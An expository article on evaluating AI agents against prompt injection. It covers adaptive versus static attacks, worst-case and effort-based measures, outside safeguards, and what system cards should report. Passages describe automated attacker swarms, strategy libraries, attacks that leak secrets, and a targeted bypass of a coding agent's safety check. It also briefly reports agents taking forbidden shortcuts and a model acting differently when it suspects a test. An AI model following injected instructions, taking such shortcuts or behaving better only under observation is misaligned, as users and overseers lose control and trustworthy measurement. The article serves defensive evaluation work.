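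*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks, using the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, this rate averaged 21.7% across defences for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attackers, who could watch the agent's behaviour and revise their attacks. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which probably inflates the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

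He and colleagues also trained agents to check each action against the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, with averages of 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. With 40 cases per attack, that is seven and nine successes in 240 runs. If every success came on a different case, an attacker who tried all six methods would have succeeded in 17.5% of cases on the first model and 22.5% on the second.

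Static tests are now of little use for measuring leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes static benchmarks as saturated since mid-2025. Tests that use human-written attacks are nearly saturated too, as replayed attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

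Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a group of sixteen AI agents that shared notes and could make a total of 320 queries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted the attacks in 87% of 100 scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320. The attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. They couldn't see the defender's reasoning, but they started with a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. The researchers had switched off Google's safeguards outside the model.

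The attacker's goals in this test were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user had asked for a tutoring session. A model might follow that instruction and still refuse to send a stranger money. The 66% therefore measures how well the model ignores outside instructions, and the model's protection rate against theft could be higher. The change of goal may also explain part of the difference from the older tests.

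Google DeepMind had already found in 2025 that a model's resistance to old attacks can be a misleading measure of its safety. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist prompt injection, with attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell to 18%. But when they used three automated methods to attack Gemini 2.5 directly, the best one stole a passport number in 94.6% of test conversations in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario, using 2,160 queries in each. Adding a warning to the prompt cut the success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, so even a defence that depends on the model can withstand some adaptive attacks.

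Adapting to the defence doesn't always help the attacker. Shi and colleagues ran three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defence. They suspect that some defences gave the attack's search misleading feedback, as some defences for image classifiers had done. An evaluator who runs only adaptive attacks could therefore overestimate protection too.

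A fixed set of attacks can also be a demanding test if the people who wrote them adapted to the defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attacked an email assistant, knowing how its defences worked. When the organisers later replayed the attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, 32% succeeded, compared with less than 5% for attacks in earlier benchmarks. The contest attacks had been fitted to other models, so people working directly against Meta-SecAlign might have done better.

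### Measures of the tail

Robust accuracy takes the worst attack on each case and then averages over cases. But an attacker may be able to choose the case too, and the average hides the weakest ones. Suppose an evaluator has measured a protection rate for each of n scenarios and sorted them from lowest to highest, p₁ to pₙ. Three measures describe the weak end:

- The minimum is p₁, the protection rate in the weakest scenario.
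- The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction q of scenarios: (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₘ)/m, where m = q·n.
- The share above a threshold is the fraction of scenarios with a protection rate of at least t.

Agent G faces 20 scenarios. Its protection rate is 100% in sixteen of them and 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% in the other four, so its mean is (1,600 + 260)/20 = 93%. Those four scenarios are its worst fifth and average 260/4 = 65%, and its minimum is 30%. The table compares agent G with agent H, which has a protection rate of 93% in every scenario.

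| | Mean | Mean of worst fifth | Minimum | Share of scenarios at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent G | 93% | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| Agent H | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0% |

An attacker who can choose the scenario succeeds 70% of the time against G and 7% of the time against H. However, the share of scenarios above the threshold is higher for G, because H scores just below the threshold in all of them. That share suits a buyer who needs each task to meet a fixed standard and can withhold the tasks that don't. If an attacker can pick any task, the minimum or the mean of the worst fifth is more useful.

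The measures can disagree on real agents as well. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran models 50 times each on data-collection tasks with faults in the environment but no attacker. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same mean score, 0.930 and 0.924. GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku, but its worst fifth of runs averaged 0.720, compared with 0.799 for Haiku. GPT-5's lowest score was 0, and Haiku's was 0.787.

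None of these measures reflects how much damage a failure does. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent run by the damage it causes and gives the worst runs the most weight, because the average can be low even when a few runs are disastrous.

The minimum also tends to be lower than the true worst rate, because it picks out scenarios that had bad luck. If an evaluator runs each of H's 20 scenarios ten times, there is a 96% chance that at least one will have a measured protection rate of 80% or lower, even though the true rate is 93% in all of them. The worst-fifth mean has the same bias to a smaller degree. Running the weakest scenarios again and reporting only the new results removes the bias.

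### An observed minimum depends on the search

Limited search causes the opposite error, because it can make worst-case protection look higher than it is. An evaluator tries only some of the possible attacks, and one they didn't try may succeed more often. Apart from sampling error, the lowest protection rate they observe is therefore an upper bound on worst-case protection.

The bound measured for a single model can change a lot depending on the attack. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models, which had 150 queries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was itself the attacker, it resisted 87% of the time. In the calendar scenario tested by Shi and colleagues, one method never succeeded against Gemini 2.5, so an evaluator using only that method would have reported perfect protection. Another method succeeded 94.6% of the time.

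An adaptive attacker can also succeed suddenly after a long run of failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets. The attacker made ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, no defence had failed completely. Five that relied at least partly on a model to recognise or refuse attacks later leaked nearly everything, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, each after a long stretch of scores near zero. An evaluator who stopped at round 200 would have counted two of them as unbroken.

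The defender's resistance rate also depends on what the attacker carries over from other scenarios. After 150 queries from Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios when the attacker had a fixed library of strategies, but in only 5% when it started with no library and could save whatever worked. When the attacker can save strategies, success in one scenario makes the next easier, so the scenarios aren't independent and the usual confidence intervals don't apply.

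A stronger search can find errors in the scoring as well as in the agent. Nasr and colleagues describe an automated attacker that raised its score by exploiting a quirk of the scoring method without defeating the defence. They checked every reported success by hand. Without such checks, the worst case found by a search over many attacks may be a scoring error rather than a failure of the agent.

### Whether only the worst case matters

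Many security researchers argue that the worst case is the only result that matters. An average over attacks measures the risk from an attacker who picks them at random, which real attackers don't do. If an agent resists 99 kinds of attack and falls for one, an attacker needs only that one and can reuse it against every customer who runs the same agent.

Shi and colleagues define safety as preventing harm under normal conditions and security as performance in the worst case. For a battery, safety concerns how often it fails by itself, and security concerns how easily someone can make it fail remotely. Nasr and colleagues add that the attacker should know the defence and have a computing budget that the evaluator doesn't artificially restrict. On this view, a test can show that a serious attempt to break a defence failed, but it can't prove that the defence is robust.

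Taken literally, though, this standard gives almost every model the same score. Attackers produced every violation on every model in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, and beat every challenge in the contest by Nasr and colleagues. Customers can't use such a score to choose between products, and developers can't use it to check whether this year's model is better than last year's.

Differences between worst-case results may come from how the testers searched for attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they didn't use the same benchmarks and attacks for all of them. A developer who reports the lowest protection rate it found also has a reason not to search very hard, since more searching can lower that rate but never raise it.

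The worst case also doesn't reflect how much effort an attack takes. If a bank blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, an attack that takes 300 tries is less dangerous than one that works at once. Even Shi and colleagues, who define security by the worst case, note that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. They say that in practice most defences make an attack harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

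Nasr and colleagues deliberately left the cost of attacks out of their study. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, as with encryption, but they don't place the same trust in a system that would take a few days of computing time to break. The objection that attacks cost too much is also weak when attackers can practise on their own copy of a product, where the deployed system's blocks don't apply. Shi and colleagues found highly successful attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10 each, and tested them on conversations that weren't used in the search. An attacker who can reuse such an attack on thousands of people spends almost nothing per victim.

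### Protection against effort

Evaluators can answer most of these objections by plotting protection against the attacker's effort. The curve shows the share of scenarios still unbroken after the attacker has used a budget B, and it never rises as B grows. A single-attempt test gives the curve's first point, and the worst case is the level the curve would eventually reach. The table shows part of such a curve for the models Kurakin and colleagues tested, with a weaker attacker for comparison.

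| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

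Judging these models takes more than one column, because four models score 1% under the strongest attack, and the weakest attack doesn't reveal that Gemini 4 Argon can be broken. That model lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 in the next 170, so its losses showed no sign of levelling off when the budget ran out. The search by Nasr and colleagues mostly stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so more effort by the same attacker would probably have changed their results less than it would have changed Gemini 4 Argon's.

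Protection can fall steeply within an ordinary number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with an adaptive attacker. The attack success rates correspond to protection of 95.3% after one attempt, 66.4% after ten and 37.0% after a hundred.

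Which of two systems is better may depend on the attacker's budget, because their attack success curves can cross. *Fair ASR* (2026) plots success rates for budgets of 1 to 100 queries and finds that the ranking of attack methods also changes with the budget.

The number of attempts attackers need can also distinguish defences that all fail eventually. In the email contest by Abdelnabi and colleagues, attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat a language model that screened messages as to beat the text classifiers. That is an advantage if each attempt risks exposing the attacker, even though the worst-case result is the same.

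Several researchers have tried to reduce the curve to one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit for a success on the first query and less for a later one, whereas the ordinary rate counts both equally. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of strategies and the turns per strategy, and combines success and the attacker's effort in one robustness score. Feng and colleagues propose reporting the number of attempts needed to break a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Their forecasting method can estimate this number from a small test, but not for an attacker who learns.

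*TRACE* (2026) calculates the average cost of a success:

cost per success = average spending per case / attack success rate.

Dividing this by the same figure without the defence shows how many times more effort an attack takes with the defence. The result depends heavily on when the attacker gives up. Suppose that with one defence, half of all cases break on the first query and the rest never do, while with another, every case breaks on the hundredth query. An attacker who tries up to 100 queries per case needs (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 101 queries per success against the first defence and 100 against the second, so the two look about equally strong. But an attacker who moves to the next case after one failed query needs only two queries per success against the first defence and never breaks the second.

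The curve also depends on how effort is measured. Nasr and colleagues point out that people write attacks more slowly than programs do but may need fewer queries, so comparing the two by queries alone is misleading. Money or time may be a fairer measure, but both change as models become cheaper and faster. Each curve also describes only one attacker. A better attacker produces a lower curve at the same budget, as the table shows for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

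### Safeguards outside the model

A search for attacks can put an upper bound on worst-case protection, but establishing a lower bound requires ruling out whole classes of attack. That is easier for a safeguard outside the model, such as a program that checks every payment against a fixed list, because its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

Some safeguards of this kind have held up under adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, on AgentDojo with a small open model. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, at 2.6%. The evidence is limited because the researchers tried only one hand-written attack template, and a weak agent may follow an attacker's instructions but fail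 to complete the task. They also warn that developers have tested most such safeguards mainly on static benchmarks, the same kind of testing that made the defences inside models look so strong.

Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any chatbot reply repeating part of the secret instructions, and found no leaks in three campaigns of 5,000 attacks each. If each campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur recommends, three clean trials alone would still allow an attack success rate of up to 63% per campaign. The better reason to trust the filter is that it only compares two strings, so an attacker can't persuade it to let a reply through. However, the test also detected leaks by matching strings, so both the filter and the test would have missed a secret revealed in another form. The researchers also work mostly for a company that sells AI security testing.

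The other defences also gave protection when they were combined without the filter. In 5,000 attacks, that version leaked only fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because attacks on them would certainly fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Injected text can't add a payment to a plan that already exists. But these defences make many tasks difficult or impossible, because the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do.

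CaMeL, a well-known system of this type, also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before the agent acts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when the policy checks were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Some requests are hard for any policy to handle, such as when a user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. If an attacker has edited the file, the agent has the user's permission to follow the attacker's instructions.

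## What an agent safety report should state

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Recent cards cover prompt injection in some detail. But developers make different choices about attackers, attempts and safeguards, so percentages from different cards are rarely comparable.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates at three attempt budgets. The rates come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark runs 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected the attacks from its public competitions because they had worked on many models.

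| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Opus 5's rate grew about twelvefold over fifteen attempts, so most of its failures must have come from scenarios where it fails only occasionally. More attempts would probably have raised the rate further.

The card's text gives these rates without margins of error, but readers can calculate one. Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs, so the 1.0% rate at fifteen attempts is based on five successful attacks. The Wilson interval for the single-run failure rate is 0.03% to 0.16%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many runs share a scenario.

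Anthropic gives margins elsewhere in the card, but its method is unreliable near 100%. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts about elections, with a margin of plus or minus 0.66 points, which puts the top of the range at an impossible 100.33%. Opus 5 scored 100% on the same prompts and has no margin. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5.1 would be 98.1% to 99.9%, and by the rule of three Opus 5 could fail up to 1% of the time.

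A report should also state which system faced the attacks. In about half of the coding runs, a safety classifier blocked Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The coding result therefore describes the two models together, which is also what customers get. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection, but other developers' models may have had such protection. One of those models, Qwen 3.8, was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred.

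A benchmark can also change under the same name. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported its attack success rate after fifteen attempts as 2.0%. The rate is 4.8% in the later Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic explains that it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, so the increase is not evidence that Opus 5 became less safe. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the original 2.0%, rather than 4.8%, would badly underestimate the improvement.

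All of these attacks are static, and Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions hadn't targeted. Anthropic warns that static attacks can give a false sense of security and adds adaptive tests for coding and computer use. For coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains on the test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't do that, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The web browsing attacks were found by testing Claude Opus 4.7, so they are adaptive only for that older model. Anthropic reports all these results with and without its injection filters.

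Splitting the results this way can change what a buyer concludes, because an average can hide large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

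OpenAI separates direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% protection against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for agents that read strangers' emails. Its second decimal place is almost certainly noise, since even a margin of error of 0.1 points would require about 100,000 independent attempts.

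For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the indirect attack success rate between 2.94% and 3.77%. It also names OpenAI's attacker in the direct tests, an automated model called GPT-Red. Naming the attacker is important because a model's protection rate can depend on it. On an internal copy of the arena from the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. GPT-5.1's protection rate was therefore 16% against GPT-Red and 87% against humans.

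Google DeepMind has published comparable detail in research papers. Its study of attacking agent swarms names the attacker, gives results for two query budgets and reports that Google's external safeguards were off.

### What a public tracker adds

An independent tester can run the same test on every developer's models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this with 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its front page shows three percentages for each of several new models:

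| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. The cheating column gives the share of runs in which an agent doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved, took a forbidden shortcut. In one case from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. A cheating rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that the agent resists 99.2% of attacks.

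The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, each run repeatedly, so a score of 8% could come from an agent that cheats every time in two scenarios or one that cheats occasionally across many. A company could avoid using the agent in the two bad scenarios, but that wouldn't help if the cheating were more widespread.

A report should also define "attempt". The tracker's figures for its public competitions count each user message as an attempt. An attacker who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation therefore has a 10% success rate, or 100% if the tester counts conversations. The misuse benchmarks include multi-turn jailbreaks, so an attempt there presumably covers a whole conversation. In one set of competition figures, 157,308 of 5.7 million messages succeeded, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so beginners probably lowered the rate.

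### The argument against a lone percentage

Whether an agent is safe enough to deploy depends on how it performs in its weakest scenarios and how much effort an attack takes. The average success rate of a single attack attempt determines neither, so it isn't enough to decide whether to deploy the agent.

An average attack success rate is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand strangers and moves on than from one who picks a target and keeps trying. For the mass email, the average predicts the expected number of victims quite well, provided the test's scenarios resemble the strangers' inboxes, but it can't predict how far the actual number might be from that expectation. If the thousand agents run the same model, the email might work on nearly all of them or on none.

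The average attack success rate does not determine how many scenarios are highly vulnerable or how many will break under repeated attempts, but a low average limits both. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on average, at most 2% of scenarios can have a success rate of 50% or more, and ten plain attempts per scenario can break at most 9.6% of scenarios. These limits are useful when the average is very low, and they assume that the attacker only repeats attacks like those in the test.

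An attack success rate measured on one set of attacks doesn't apply to a new attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Auto Mode, an automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that never asked the agent to do anything harmful, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because even if the 72 scenarios count as only 72 independent trials, the upper bound on the original success rate is about 4%.

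A single average may be good enough for accidental exposure to common attacks, but it is not enough for targeted attacks, mainly because attackers can adapt.

### Objections to reporting more

Buyers and regulators need a figure they can compare. Someone choosing between twenty models won't read twenty system cards, and a regulator needs a threshold that companies can't argue their way around. A simple benchmark can also settle some questions. In Kaur's example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. One failure in 520 prompts is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would usually fail about five times.

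A report can still lead with one number if everyone calculates it the same way. The protection rate after ten attempts by a specified attacker would be as easy to rank as the rate after one, and closer to what a buyer needs to know. The tracker's numbers are comparable because one tester ran the same test on every model, and they would remain comparable if the other results were published too.

A ranking also needs a rule for ignoring small gaps. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a difference between two systems shouldn't decide a release if reasonable changes to the test can produce a difference of the same size. In their deception test, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of conversations with one model playing the user and over 90% with another. Rerunning the original set-up gave scores from 82% to 87%, so a five-point lead on that test would mean very little.

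Cost is a more serious objection. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and the company has paid out over $1 million in total. Few developers can afford such a contest for each release. Automated attackers should be cheaper, and GPT-Red's results suggest that they can also be better than people, although OpenAI has not compared the two on every kind of task.

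A well-chosen attack campaign may also be worth the money. Kaur considers one that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts passed without a failure, for judging whether a model fails 1 time in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. These success rates are illustrative and would be hard to measure for a real campaign. A campaign that breaks 90% of safe and unsafe models alike wastes money because its result doesn't help distinguish them. Recording results at several budgets makes that waste less likely.

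Detailed results might help attackers, but customers who don't have them may deploy an agent where it is weakest. In Anthropic's card, attackers given fifteen attempts succeed against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Those rates show attackers where to start, but an attacker with an account can find that out by trying. The dangerous details are the attacks themselves, and a report doesn't need to include them. Gray Swan publishes rates while keeping its test items private. A developer can similarly publish how many scenarios its agent often fails, and describe them only to auditors until it has fixed them.

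The last objection is that nobody can reproduce an adaptive result. The attacker may be a private model, it acts partly at random, and both it and the agent may be unavailable in a year. A developer could also choose a weak attacker and report a flattering score. Replaying saved attacks only partly restores reproducibility. In the study by Jain and colleagues, saved attacks worked again on the same model about two-thirds of the time.

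Other researchers can still check much of the process. Fogliato and colleagues record every choice in a written specification, including the models that play the user and the judge, and save the output of each stage. Someone who doubts the judge can then rescore the saved conversations without repeating the attacks. For an adaptive test, the record should include the attacker's name and version, its budget, what information it had and what it carried over between scenarios. Running the whole search several times would show how much the result depends on luck. The result would still be less repeatable than a static benchmark's, but more useful than a repeatable score against outdated attacks.

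### A minimum report

Each entry in the table prevents a mistake that readers could easily make with a bare percentage.

| Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| System tested, threat model and counting rule | Comparing rates that count different things, such as messages and conversations |
| Confidence interval | Treating a small lead or a perfect score as proof |
| Number of runs, separate from the number of scenarios | Taking 72 scenarios run ten times for 720 independent tests |
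| Spread across scenarios | Assuming that every task is as safe as the average |
| Rates at several attempt budgets | Assuming that the attacker gives up after one failure |
| Flip rate after one more turn | Taking a first refusal as final |
| Adaptive result, with the attacker and budget named | Taking resistance to known attacks for resistance to new ones |
| Judge's errors, with the number of cases people checked | Counting false alarms as failures, or missed attacks as protection |
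| Performance on harmless tasks | Mistaking inaction for safety |

The report should first list which safeguards were on during testing. Buyers of an agent sold with a filter need the result with that filter on, but a company building its own product on the bare model needs the result without it.

A report may also need to state whether the agent recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model. In 43% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, internal signs suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit didn't measure prompt injection, but an agent that is more careful when it suspects a test would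 also have an inflated protection rate. Measuring the effect is still difficult, so it is hard to require of every developer.

Any perfect protection rate should appear with a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI added this warning to the alignment results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it.

### One headline, rewritten

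Suppose a developer announces that its office agent "blocks 97% of prompt injections". The table shows what a minimum report might look like, using invented figures and an invented attacker.

| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
| System, threat model and counting rule | Agent with its input filter on. The attacker controls one incoming email and doesn't know the agent's instructions. There are 200 scenarios with one fixed attack each. The agent fails if it makes the payment or sends the message the attacker wanted. |
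| Protection rate and interval | 194 of 200 resisted in the first run, or 97% (95% Wilson interval 93.6% to 98.6%) |
| Runs | Five runs of all 200 scenarios, with 193 to 195 resisted in each |
| Spread across scenarios | 188 never failed, six failed once, three failed three times and three failed every time |
| Attempt budgets | 97.0% protected with one attempt, 95.2% with three and 94.0% with five |
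| Flip rate | A second email in the same session broke 29 of the 194 cases that had held, or 14.9% (10.6% to 20.6%) |
| Adaptive result | The automated attacker Lockpick 2, starting afresh on each scenario with up to 100 queries, broke 21 of 50 randomly chosen scenarios, leaving 58% protected (44.2% to 70.6%) |
| Judge's errors | People confirmed all six failures in the first run and found no missed attacks in 100 of the 194 passes |
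| Harmless tasks | 168 of 200 completed with the filter on, or 84%, and 176 with it off, or 88% |

The developer could truthfully have announced 97%, 94% or 58%. It could also have announced 82.5%, because 165 of the 200 cases were still protected after the second email. None of these figures is the agent's real safety level, and a buyer should choose the one that best matches the attackers they expect. A company whose agent reads email from the public should probably give the most weight to the 58%, even though its interval is the widest.

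The spread of failures across scenarios is most useful to the developer. Three scenarios account for 15 of the 30 failures over the five runs, so fixing those three would halve the average attack success rate. The results by number of attempts show the same concentration. Five attempts broke 6% of scenarios, but they would have broken about 14% if every scenario had failed 3% of the time.

Based on the judge's entry, up to four of the 94 passes that nobody checked could also be failures, at 95% confidence, which would lower the first run's protection rate to 95%.

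Most of this takes little effort. The headline percentage took 200 runs. Stating the threat model and the counting rule and calculating the interval require no more runs. A single set of 800 more runs provides the variation between runs, the spread across scenarios and the rates at several budgets. The flip rate requires a person or a program to write 194 more messages, and the harmless tasks take 400 runs. Checking the judge means reading 106 records, which takes about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

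The adaptive test takes the most resources, since it needs up to 5,000 queries, 25 times as many runs as the headline figure, and access to a good attacker. A small developer may have to use fewer scenarios or a weaker attacker, and the report should then give the wide interval and name that attacker. If the developer ran no adaptive test, the entry should read "not tested" so that buyers don't assume the 97% covers it.
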